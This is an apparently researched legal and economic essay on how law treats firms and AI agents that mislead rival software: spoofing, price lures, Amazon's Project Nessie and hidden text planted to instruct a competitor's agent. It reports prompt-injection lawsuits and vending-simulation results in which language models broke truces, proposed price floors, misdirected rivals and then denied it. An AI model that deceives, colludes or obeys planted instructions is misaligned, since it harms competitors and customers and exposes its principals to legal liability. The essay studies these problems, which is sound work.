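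In June 2025, OpenEvidence sued Doximity, an American company that runs an online network for doctors. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors to make OpenEvidence's system reveal proprietary code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. In September, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the suit and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle fair competition (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025).

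A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* reported in November 2025 that this left only one of the three cases pending. The Doximity case was still active later that month, so the suit against Pathway must have ended by then.

In 2026 the court let the computer-fraud claim against Doximity proceed. At this stage a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Doximity's engineers did what OpenEvidence alleges.

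The ruling is of limited use to B in the planted-text case. Anyone who types into OpenEvidence's chatbot clearly sends text to OpenEvidence's computers, and the main dispute is over permission. When A leaves text on its own website, B can easily show that it never permitted A to direct its agent, but it struggles to show that A accessed anything. The OpenEvidence cases would be a closer precedent if B ran a sales chatbot that could set prices and A posed as a customer and typed instructions into it.

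### British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits planted text better than the CFAA does. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 17 defines securing access to include using a program, which a person does by causing a computer to run it, so the person doesn't have to enter the computer. A could therefore commit the offence by making B's agent run B's order-placing program, even if A learned nothing.

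Section 3 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer if the person intends to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough. A would have to know that the act was unauthorised. The maximum sentence is ten years.

DPP v Lennon (2006) suggests how an English court might apply section 3 to a hidden instruction. A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that a company with an email server consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, B consents to its agent reading A's page for information, but not to A giving the agent orders. The sender's purpose can therefore limit the recipient's consent in English law, whereas in Van Buren the officer's purpose in making a search did not limit his access.

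In Zezev v Governor of Brixton Prison (2002), the High Court held that making a computer record the wrong sender for a message impairs the reliability of the computer's data. Hidden text that imitates a message from B might do the same if B's agent stores it as B's instruction. Both decisions concerned an earlier version of section 3, which Parliament has since broadened.

A's best defence would be that publishing a page on its own site is not an act "in relation to" B's computer. This argument is plausible if the text addresses every visiting agent, but weaker if A wrote it specifically for B's agent. The statute creates only criminal offences, so B could not sue A under it for losses.

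### European Union law

Directive 2013/40 sets minimum rules that EU countries must include in their criminal law, and it covers less than the British act. Its offence of illegal access requires the offender to infringe a security measure, and a page that anyone may read has none. Prosecutors might argue that the model's training to ignore planted instructions is a security measure and that A's text defeated it, but this would stretch the term's usual meaning.

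The directive's offence of system interference requires someone to seriously hinder or interrupt a system's functioning, for example by inputting or transmitting data, and causing one bad trade does not meet that test. A separate offence of data interference covers deleting, damaging or altering data without right, so it could apply if the hidden text made B's agent overwrite its saved strategy. Countries may leave minor cases unpunished.

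A later EU law on payment fraud, Directive 2019/713, may fit the bad trade better. It requires countries to punish anyone who intentionally causes a transfer of money, and an unlawful loss to another person, by introducing or transmitting computer data without right. The person must also be seeking an unlawful gain. A's text caused B to pay $2,000 too much, and A kept the money. The dispute would be over whether A had the right to publish such text on its own page. Countries can also go further than either directive, as Germany does with its computer fraud offence.

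### False feeds, bait orders and price lures

Whether planting a false report is computer misuse depends mainly on how A gets it into the feed. If A posts it from its own account on a public forum, A has used the forum as any member can. If A breaks into a news agency's account, as the Syrian Electronic Army did in 2013, the break-in is an offence whether the report is true or false. The agency is the most obvious victim, but B might also try to recover the cost of investigating its agent's trades.

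Bait orders and price lures almost never count as computer misuse. An exchange invites its members to send orders, and anyone can see the prices on a shop's website. The rival firm's software reads these orders and prices because the firm wants it to, and it reacts according to the firm's own rule or model. The Norwegian day traders who exploited Timber Hill's software never entered its computers or changed its program.

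The Peraire-Bueno brothers' trap for sandwich bots is harder to classify. It resembles SQL injection, because a malformed input (the invalid header) made the relay disclose trades it would otherwise have kept hidden. Prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud rather than unauthorised access, so the court never had to decide whether the relay's acceptance of the signature made the access authorised.

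## Hard competition and unfair competition

Some tactics that cost Firm B money are not crimes. These include most price lures and many bait orders that Firm A is willing to honour. B's only remaining recourse is a civil claim, and whether it should have one depends on how far a firm may go in misleading a rival.

### The case for permission

Firms routinely hide things from rivals, and American law has long tolerated silence. In Laidlaw v. Organ (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned before the seller did that the War of 1812 was over. The seller's side asked him whether there was any news that might affect the price of tobacco. He bought a large quantity, and the price then rose by 30% to 50%. The Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share what he knew, but that neither party could say or do anything to mislead the other. It ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether he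 had misled the seller.

Bluffing goes further, because it can involve saying something false. A buyer who would pay $100 may insist that $90 is its limit. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, such a claim doesn't ordinarily count as a statement of material fact, because negotiators by convention don't take it as one.

That defence works only where both sides know the convention. It covers the price lure, because everyone knows that shops set prices with their rivals in mind. It may also cover a bait order that the trader honours, since witnesses in the Norwegian case said that traders generally accepted the tactic. It doesn't cover spoofing on an exchange whose rules require every order to be genuine. No convention allows site owners to give commands to visitors' software through a web page. The defence doesn't cover false stories in a news feed either, because a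 feed is useful only if readers can generally believe it.

Another argument for allowing this conduct is that B chose its software, keeps the profits when it works, and can often fix it for less than a lawsuit would cost. For example, the seller whose entire stock A bought at $60 could have limited each customer to two units.

Compensation might also subsidise bad design. Suppose baiting costs B $50,000 a year and a better program would cost $20,000. B will buy the better program if it bears its own losses, but has no reason to if A must repay the $50,000.

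But this calculation leaves out how A would respond. If A expects to pay for the damage, it will probably stop baiting B, and then nobody loses the $50,000 or needs to spend the $20,000. Making B defend itself is worthwhile only if A's tactic does some good, or if courts can't distinguish it from trading that does. The Norwegian day traders arguably did some good by prompting Timber Hill to correct its quotes, though telling the firm about the problem might have had the same effect.

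B can also protect itself better in some cases than in others. Simple limits on price and quantity stop most bait orders and price lures. But a false report can have the same wording as a true one, and planted instructions still often worked on shopping agents running on GPT-5. So the argument that B should have been more careful is weak for planted text and the false feed. Courts are also reluctant to accept a victim's carelessness as an excuse for lying. In 2002, Britain's highest court refused to reduce damages for deceit on that ground.

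### The case against permission

If firms may mislead each other freely, they have to spend money on defences that don't improve any product. Fortune (2017) described retailers blocking rivals' price-collecting bots while trying to get their own past the rivals' defences. According to PYMNTS, Amazon once blocked the tool Walmart used to monitor Amazon's prices, and Walmart spent weeks finding a way around the block.

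Amazon didn't mislead anyone by blocking a bot, however, and ordinary secrecy also makes rivals spend money, so wasted spending alone can't justify banning a tactic. It is a stronger objection to planted text and false feeds, because every firm with an agent would have to check every page and report, with no benefit to customers.

Deception also makes prices less reliable. Spoofed bids and bait purchases show demand that doesn't exist, and other people may trade at the resulting price. A price lure distorts prices less because A will sell at the price it posts, but an offer of one unit at $61 is still a poor guide to what fifty units would cost.

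The harm to third parties varies widely. When A bought out B's stock at $60 and resold it at $100, customers paid only $1 more per unit than B had been charging before the lure, and almost all the loss fell on B, which had chosen the rule.

A lure that pulls prices up has the opposite effect, because B earns more and its customers pay higher prices. Musolff found that upward resets on Amazon eventually had this effect where there were few competitors. Harm to third parties is therefore a strong objection to this tactic, even though B may welcome it.

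### Does spoofing hurt only those who read other people's orders?

A defender of spoofing can argue that it harms only traders who try to profit from other people's intentions. An investor who relies on her own research ignores the false bids and may sell at a better price because of them. On this view, spoofing also protects large investors, because fast traders can no longer trust the order book and find it harder to trade ahead of a large order.

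The simulations in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* partly support this. Traders who learned from the order book lost money, and those who ignored it gained. But these gains and the spoofer's extra profit were together far smaller than the losses. Most of what the learning traders lost was not gained by anyone else, because spoofing had stopped some worthwhile trades or matched the wrong buyers and sellers.

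Market makers need to read the order book to quote good prices, but the argument also treats reading it as a kind of eavesdropping. If spoofing makes a market maker widen the gap between its bid and ask from 2 cents to 3, trading with it costs everyone half a cent more per share. An investor who never looks at the order book would pay $5 more to buy 1,000 shares. The simulations had no market maker of this kind, so they may understate the harm to bystanders.

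A bait order is easier to defend when the trader honours it. If B's agent raises its quotes after each one-share purchase, the loss falls mainly on B, and B can change the agent's rule. Until B does, other investors may still trade at the distorted price.

### Civil claims between competitors

Most American states let a firm sue someone who wrongfully disrupts its business relations. B usually has to show that it expected to do business with someone else, that A knew of this and intended to disrupt it, and that B lost money as a result. In California, B must also show that A's conduct was wrongful for some reason other than the interference itself, such as fraud, so taking a customer by offering a lower price isn't enough.

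This claim fits a case where a false feed makes B overprice its goods and lose buyers. If A instead plants text that makes B's agent buy A's own shares at too high a price, B would have to sue for deceit or under securities law, because A has not disrupted B's relations with anyone else.

Unfair competition is a looser category. The federal Lanham Act lets a firm sue over a rival's false advertising, but a lie that reaches only B's software is probably not advertising. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. But a competitor that sues over a practice as "unfair" must show something close to an antitrust violation, and courts cannot award damages under the California law.

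Some European laws are broader. Germany prohibits deliberately obstructing a competitor, and Norway requires good business practice between firms. Either rule might cover a hidden instruction that contains no false statement. English law has no general claim for unfair competition, so B would need a specific claim such as deceit.

Platform terms can offer a quicker remedy. If A breaks a marketplace's ban on fake listings, the marketplace can suspend A's account without waiting for a court, but B can usually only complain to the marketplace.

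Antitrust law protects competition in a market rather than individual competitors. To prove monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must show that the defendant has monopoly power and gained or kept it by conduct that damages rivals' opportunities and isn't competition on the merits. The section also covers attempts, but only if the defendant comes dangerously close to a monopoly. In Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson (1993), the Supreme Court protected price cuts that stay above the seller's costs, whatever the motive. That rule would protect A's $61 lure if the unit cost A $50.

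Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct that the Sherman Act allows. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so B would have to persuade the agency to act.

| Legal basis | Who can act on it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with business relations | B | Proving a separate wrong and lost business with someone else |
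| Lanham Act, false advertising | B | The lie must appear in advertising |
| Platform terms | Usually the platform | The terms must ban the tactic |
| Sherman Act, section 2 | Government, or a firm that suffers antitrust harm | A must have monopoly power or be close to it |
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | Proving that the method was unfair |

### Fake bookings

Ride-hailing companies use software to assign drivers to passengers. Someone who books a ride intending to cancel it misleads this software much as a trader who places a spoofed bid misleads a market maker.

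Ryan Smythe, a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft, sued its larger rival Uber in 2016. He claimed that Uber drivers had used fake Lyft accounts and disposable phones to send him and hundreds of other Lyft drivers in California to phoney pickups. The scheme was allegedly part of Operation SLOG, Uber's campaign to recruit drivers. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that a state judge had refused to let Uber move the dispute to private arbitration.

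Sidecar, a smaller competitor, closed in December 2015. Its successor, SC Innovations, made a similar accusation in a 2018 lawsuit. According to PYMNTS, the suit alleged that Uber executives had directed "clandestine campaigns" that flooded Sidecar's drivers with fraudulent requests. The suit also accused Uber of predatory pricing.

Judge Joseph Spero dismissed the antitrust claims in January 2020, partly because SC Innovations had not said enough about Uber's market power, according to Law Street Media's *Court Rules that Uber Must Face Antitrust Suit*. SC Innovations amended the complaint, and in May he let it try to prove that Uber had attempted to monopolise the business. The May ruling didn't establish that Uber had placed any fake bookings, or that fake bookings alone would violate the Sherman Act.

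The dispute over market power shows why section 2 is poorly suited to this tactic. Section 2 depends on market power, but a small company can flood a rival with false requests as easily as a large one. Interference with business relations fits better, because the false requests keep the rival's drivers from picking up real passengers.

The arguments for permitting this tactic are weak. Drivers lose time and fuel, although they didn't design the software that sent them. The company could require a deposit for every ride, but that would burden honest passengers. Companies also don't offer ride-hailing on the understanding that some passengers are bluffing.

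### Decoy prices for competitors' bots

A retailer that recognises a competitor's price-collecting bot can block it or show it a false price. Suppose A sells an item for $100 and B's software sets its price 1% below A's. If A shows B's bot a price of $120, B charges $118.80 instead of $99. A's real customers still see $100, so A wins sales that B would have made. Anyone who buys from B without comparing prices pays an extra $19.80.

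Evidence that retailers do this is thin. In the opinion piece *'Web Scraping' Is Now an Online Arms Race*, Halevy, a data security consultant, claims that some companies gain an advantage by distorting what their competitors see. Mavlers, a marketing agency, advises online shops to vary the prices they show to suspected bots by a few cents, such as $198.73 instead of $199, and says this doesn't mean showing fake prices. A difference of 27 cents would do B little harm, but the same principle applies if the shop wouldn't sell at the price it showed.

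Research has shown that decoy prices are feasible. In *Scraping airlines bots*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues (2021) describe a platform they built that imitates airlines' websites and can change the prices it shows to bots. They designed it as a defence against unauthorised travel agencies and price-comparison sites, whose bots use a great deal of the airlines' computing capacity. The paper does not show that airlines use decoys to mislead each other.

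A decoy is easier to justify than most false feeds because A has no duty to help B undercut it, and B may be breaking the terms of A's website by sending a bot. Giving the bot believable data may also work better than blocking it, since a blocked bot may return in disguise. But a false price that raises B's prices does more than protect A's servers, and B's customers bear some of the cost.

In a deceit claim by B, the $120 price would count as a false statement of fact, because A was charging $100. A will reply that B had no right to rely on data it had taken without permission. That reply is much stronger if A's terms clearly ban bots than if A leaves its prices open to everyone. A could avoid the deceit claim by blocking the bot instead of showing it a false price.

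### What the FTC says Project Nessie did

The FTC, which sued Amazon with a group of states in September 2023, accuses the company of manipulating other stores' pricing algorithms with truthful prices. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon normally avoided changing prices first and matched its rivals' increases and cuts to the penny. In the early 2010s, it tested whether other stores' software followed its prices and found that many competitors matched its increases.

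Amazon used this finding to build Project Nessie, which the FTC says it ran from 2014 or 2015 (the complaint gives both years) until 2019. For each product, the algorithm predicted how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase by Amazon. Amazon raised prices where this was most likely and kept the higher price once the other store had matched it.

The other store often took time to respond, and Amazon was more expensive until it did. The FTC says Amazon considered this worthwhile if competitors followed at least 20% of the time. An invented example shows how such a low rate could be profitable. Suppose an item costs Amazon $15 and Amazon sells 100 a day at $20, for a profit of $500. At $21, it sells 98 if the rival follows, earning $588, and 80 if the rival doesn't, earning $480. With a 20% chance the rival follows, the average profit is $501.60.

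The FTC takes its main figures from Amazon's own estimates:

- Nessie added $363 million to profit in 2015, although Amazon sold fewer units and took in less revenue.
- It added $334 million in 2018, including nearly $57 million from books.
- From 2016 to 2018 it added more than $1 billion in total.
- In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for almost $194 million.

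These sums don't include what shoppers overpaid at the stores that followed Amazon.

Amazon limited and rotated the affected products, which the FTC says was meant to avoid a customer backlash. It also switched Nessie off during the Christmas shopping season and its Prime Day sale, when the media and shoppers paid more attention. In January 2017, after one such break, Amazon applied the algorithm to twice as many products to recover lost profit. Later that year it expanded Nessie's use again to help close a projected $450 million gap in operating profit.

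Amazon paused Nessie in 2019, a decision the FTC attributes to its investigation and other regulatory scrutiny. In January 2022, Amazon executive Doug Herrington asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic".

### Amazon's answer

Amazon describes the same program as a limit on price matching. A spokesman said the company had used Nessie to stop matching from driving prices unsustainably low (Insurance Journal, 2023). In its court reply, Amazon (2024) argued that it had merely matched the second-lowest price for certain goods for short periods, instead of the lowest. It also argued that it had made these decisions alone, and that antitrust law doesn't forbid a firm from setting its own prices without an agreement with others.

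According to JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains*, Amazon also accused the FTC of contradicting itself by attacking the company in one part of the lawsuit for matching the lowest prices too often and in another for not matching them often enough. The FTC's theory is consistent, though, if both practices had the same effect. Matching every discount takes away a rival's reason to cut prices, and leading prices upward gives the rival a chance to raise them.

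The two descriptions of Nessie can both be true. If the cheapest store charges $20 and the next charges $21, Amazon can match the $21 price and also expect the cheapest store to follow. The dispute is over Amazon's motive. The FTC says that Amazon used Nessie on goods it was already selling at a profit, which would undermine the explanation about unsustainable prices. Nessie's predictions about whether other stores would follow are weaker evidence of motive, because a firm with an innocent reason to raise its price would also want to know whether it would lose customers.

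If the FTC is right, Amazon used Nessie to induce rivals to raise their prices, which probably made those rivals richer. ITIF (2024), an American think tank that criticised the court for letting the case continue, describes the alleged conduct as tacit coordination with rivals. That may describe the result better than "manipulation", since a store that followed Amazon could charge more without becoming more expensive than Amazon. Such a store would have trouble proving any loss, and the shoppers who paid more can't sue under section 5.

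### The state of the case in late 2026

Judge John Chun let the Nessie claim continue in *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). He took his test from a 1984 appeals court decision, which ruled against the FTC in a case about makers of petrol additives that had charged similar prices without an agreement. Under that test, such pricing is unfair only if it has an anticompetitive purpose or no independent legitimate reason.

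Taking the alleged facts as true, Chun found that the FTC had alleged an anticompetitive purpose, because Amazon had focused its increases on products where competitors matched its prices and shoppers were less likely to notice. That reasoning would be weak in a final judgment, since any firm that is the first to raise its price hopes others will follow. Amazon also argued that the claim came too late, but Chun rejected this because Amazon had switched Nessie on and off before and had discussed reviving it.

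On 16 October 2026, Amazon asked Chun to remove the Nessie claim before trial (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). A week earlier he had refused to postpone the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*), although it may overlap with a separate case brought by California. The trial is due to start in late March 2027. In late November, Amazon and the FTC opposed each other's attempts to narrow the trial, and on 4 December their economists gave Chun conflicting accounts of what Amazon's pricing policies had done (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*).

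Chun will decide the case without a jury, and will consider a remedy only if he finds that Amazon broke the law. Amazon says no court has ever held a firm liable for unfair competition under section 5 without relying on a breach of other antitrust law. If Chun holds Amazon liable on that basis over Nessie, a firm could break the law by posting a real price in the expectation that rivals' software would copy it.

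## Intent when an AI agent chose the tactic

The FTC accuses people at Amazon of designing Nessie to exploit rivals' software, but a learning agent could exploit such a weakness without being told to. Suppose Firm A tells its trading agent only to maximise profit. By trial and error, the agent discovers the bait trades described earlier, which raise the quotes of Firm B's market-making software and earn A about $500 each time. It does this 20 times a day, earning about $10,000, although nobody at A has considered B.

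Liability for manipulation, fraud and computer misuse depends mostly on what a person meant to do. Joe Hall argues in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents threaten this assumption. American courts attribute an employee's intent to a company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Software is not an employee, so a firm whose AI agent chose the tactic has the required intent only if someone at the firm had it.

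### Four states of mind

A's liability for the bait trades depends on what its people knew:

- A *ordered* the tactic if someone told the agent to bait B's software or designed it to do so.
- A *knew* of the tactic if someone saw the pattern and let it continue.
- A was *reckless* if its people ran the agent without checks despite a serious risk that they knew about, or that was too obvious to miss.
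- A *could not have foreseen* the tactic if even a careful firm would not have expected it.

A's state of mind can change while the agent is running. If a compliance officer notices the pattern on Friday and A restarts the agent on Monday, A knows of the tactic from then on, but it may still have an excuse for the first week's $50,000.

The table assumes that the conduct otherwise fits each rule.

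| Legal test | Ordered | Knew | Reckless | Could not have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Section 9(a)(2), securities | Liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Rules 10b-5 and 180.1 | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| US wire fraud | Liable | Probably liable | Disputed | Not liable |
| CFAA | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable | Not liable |
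| Article 12, misleading signals and artificial prices | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless national law requires fault |
| Article 12, false information | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

The designer of Michael Coscia's trading programs testified that Coscia had asked for decoy orders. If a learning agent had found the same tactic on its own, prosecutors would have had no such witness, and would have had to show that Coscia saw what the agent was doing and kept it running for that reason. A court would probably treat this as adopting the agent's purpose, but this is not settled.

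The American rules differ most clearly on whether recklessness is enough. Rule 180.1 expressly covers reckless conduct. In 2007 the Supreme Court noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness in private suits under Rule 10b-5. But the CFTC has said that spoofing requires more than recklessness. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, though some courts accept reckless indifference to whether a statement is true.

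A can't protect itself by refusing to find out what its agent is doing. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Switching off the agent's logs after a warning would be a good example of such avoidance.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a contract dispute over software that had sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended. That approach works for a fixed program, which does only what its author specified, but the developer of a learning agent may never have considered the tactic.

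### When failure to supervise is the only charge

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta, a researcher at a Japanese asset manager, cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's argument that a person who builds a trading program without manipulative intent may not be responsible under American law when the program manipulates a market. Nobody would then be responsible for the manipulation. Mizuta suggests requiring builders to prevent such behaviour.

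Regulated firms already have part of that duty. American brokers and CFTC-registered futures firms must supervise their trading, and EU rules require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour. If A was careless but not reckless, an American regulator may only be able to charge it with failure to supervise. That charge also fails if A tested and monitored the agent sensibly and the tactic came as a surprise.

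Many firms have no such duty. An online shop that runs a pricing agent needs no trading licence, and neither does someone who connects a language model to a personal brokerage account. B could sue for negligence, but courts rarely make a careless competitor pay for purely financial losses.

Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. The offence may not apply if the organisation's software invented a lie and no human knew about it, because such a person must have committed the fraud.

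Ropes & Gray advises firms to document what the user of a trading tool intended and to audit the tool's behaviour regularly. Audits are better evidence of good faith than documented intent, because a dishonest firm can also write "obey the law" in its instructions and never check whether the tool does.

### European rules that look at effects

Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation doesn't require proof of why A's agent gave a misleading signal or produced an artificial price, so a regulator can start from the trades. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of earlier British rules in 2010, when it held that the market maker Winterflood could be liable for market abuse even if it had no purpose of misleading or distorting the market.

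State of mind still matters for false information, criminal liability and penalties. A separate EU directive requires countries to criminalize manipulation, but only when it is serious and intentional. When setting a penalty, regulators must also consider how responsible A was. National law can add a fault requirement. Germany, for example, fines manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless.

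The case for judging the tactic by its effects is that B and other traders lose the same amount whether or not anyone at A intended the harm. A also has a reason to look for the pattern if ignorance is no defence. The main objection is that A could pay a penalty for something it had no way to prevent. Taking away the $50,000 A gained would be easier to justify than also fining A.

### Learning traders that find manipulation

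Whether A could have foreseen the tactic depends partly on how often agents find such tactics. Mizuta simulated a market for one stock with 900 simple traders that gave heavy weight to recent price trends. An AI trader followed a list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta started with 10,000 random lists. In each generation, he kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged and formed new ones by combining parts of them and making random changes. He ran 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets.

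Under the best list, the AI trader bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. The other traders saw a rising trend and bought too, so the price kept rising after the AI trader slowed its purchases. The AI trader then sold at the higher price. When Mizuta instead trained it on fixed prices that its own trades could not change, it bought when the price was low. A firm that trains an agent only on historical prices therefore has less reason to expect manipulation than one whose agent learns from a live or simulated market.

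Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once. Every list of trades also faced an identical copy of the market, so the winning list could exploit reactions that would never repeat exactly in real trading. The result shows that an agent can find manipulation by itself, but not how often agents would do so.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, derive conditions under which a market-making algorithm will learn to spoof. The algorithm can place only ordinary orders and has no separate spoofing action. In their model, spoofing means placing a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side. This is profitable when having more bids than offers in the book makes a sell order more likely to trade than a buy order, and having more offers than bids makes a buy order more likely to trade.

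Shares in Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla all met these conditions in Nasdaq data from April 2023, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. When bids for Apple far outweighed offers, traders sent 0.525 orders per second to buy at the market price, compared with 0.060 when offers far outweighed bids.

The owner's risk setting determined whether the algorithm spoofed. An algorithm set to tolerate a large holding of shares spoofed more often, and one with a strong enough aversion to large holdings never did. A could therefore encourage or prevent spoofing through a setting it chose for other reasons.

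Cartea and colleagues also calculated whether the algorithm would be better off if its large order traded. In an example using Amazon shares, spoofing was worthwhile only when the algorithm was better off if the order traded, because it could then resell the shares quickly. The American ban wouldn't cover that case, since it requires an intent to cancel. For Cisco shares, whether the algorithm was better off depended on the risk setting. A regulator with access to such an algorithm could use the same calculation as evidence of the algorithm's aim, but would still have to connect that aim to a person at A.

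Byrd's profit-seeking agent also learned to spoof. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) found that a learning agent could discover profitable manipulation from limited data when prices were moderately volatile, without knowing how the simulated market worked. Both results come from models, not from observations of real traders.

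In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) used trained agents and simpler fixed strategies to move a benchmark, a published figure that determines payments under other contracts. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more from the benchmark. The study is less informative about unintended manipulation, because its manipulator had a stake in the benchmark.

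### Language models running rival businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests language models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. It is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete at one location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Human pseudonyms hide from each model which rival is which, but not that its rivals are AI systems.

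A July 2026 round included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, says Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost each of them $1.50, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 to become the cheapest seller.

This is close to a price lure, but the lure was a promise. If Sol never meant to keep the promise, the same conduct by a human might be fraud. If Sol changed course after the others agreed, the promise was not a lie when made, but the sales records would look the same in either case. It would also be awkward for B to complain, because competitors who agree on a minimum price usually break antitrust law.

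TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed splitting up products or setting price floors anyway. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. If A's agent wrote in its logs that a tactic could be illegal, the entry would resemble an incriminating email from a trader. If A had not read the entry, it would struggle to explain why.

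Breaking truces was not a reliable way to win. Sol finished first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

Earlier models had used similar tactics. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sent rival agents to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Misdirecting rivals this way comes close to a false feed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

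The models had identified their setting as a simulation, which may have led to bolder tactics. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon's co-founder replied that it is unclear whether models tell simulated situations from real ones reliably enough to restrain what they do. The tests also rewarded only money, and a real firm might give its agent more balanced goals.

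A professional trading firm that gives a learning agent a pure profit goal in 2026 would have trouble claiming that spoofing was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly say that it did not foresee one particular trick against the rival's software. A court would have to decide whether foreseeing the general kind of behaviour is enough. A small shop that bought its pricing agent from a supplier would have a better excuse.

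### Agents trained to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent would have its own legal duties but not the rights of a legal person. This would help where A gave no improper order, because the agent's duty would not depend on what A knew. But an agent cannot pay a fine or be imprisoned, so the law would still have to hold A or the developer responsible.

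*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents with government power should obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. If trading agents followed the same rule, they would refuse orders to spoof, which would prevent the cases where intent is clearest.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law for legal duties without full personhood and examines whether such training is technically feasible. The vending tests give reason for doubt, since Opus 5 could identify the relevant law but still proposed something similar. Training can apparently reduce such behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive conduct. However, it also performed worse in the tests, and the deception returned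 with Fable 5 less than two weeks later.

In a discussion of an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic also objects that an agent that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That depends on whose preferences it follows. A wants profit, and an agent that serves A faithfully has no reason to consider B's interests.

### When courts disagree

The essay's author answers the critic that the proposal covers a defined set of rules, not every law. That set could easily include a rule against spoofing on a futures exchange. It is much harder to decide whether it should cover bait orders that A will honour, because judges in both Norway and the United States have disagreed about such trades. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many questions open. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises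 a meeting of more than forty scholars, does not claim a consensus.

The agent could estimate how a court would rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the bait trades are illegal and a 5% chance that anyone will bring a case, with a penalty of $200,000. The expected cost is $3,000, less than one day's gain, so an agent that treats the law as an expense will carry on. To follow the law in any useful sense, it would have to ignore the chance of escaping detection and refuse any trade whose risk of being illegal exceeded some limit.

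A low limit can also rule out ordinary business conduct. An agent that avoided everything a regulator had ever challenged might refuse to raise a price first while the Nessie claim is pending, although firms routinely have to do so. The firm using it would lose business to competitors with less careful agents.

The agent could also ask a person at A to approve the tactic. This addresses the intent problem directly, because anyone who approves the tactic knows about it. Trades like Coscia's happen too fast for anyone to approve each one, but A could approve or forbid a tactic once and let the agent apply that decision. However, A may prefer an agent that never asks. Courts could discourage this by treating the lack of such a check as evidence of recklessness.

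It seems best for the agent to ask when there is time, and to refuse by default until someone replies. The agent would also need to know where it is trading, since the law on the same tactic may differ between Oslo and New York.

### Harm that is thinly spread or appears late

Training an agent on past rules works best when there are clear examples to learn from. Byrd trained a program to recognise spoofing and used it to adjust the rewards that his trading agent learned from. The agent then avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though less than it could have made by spoofing. But such a program recognises only patterns similar to its examples, and might overlook a tactic like the one Mizuta's trading agent found.

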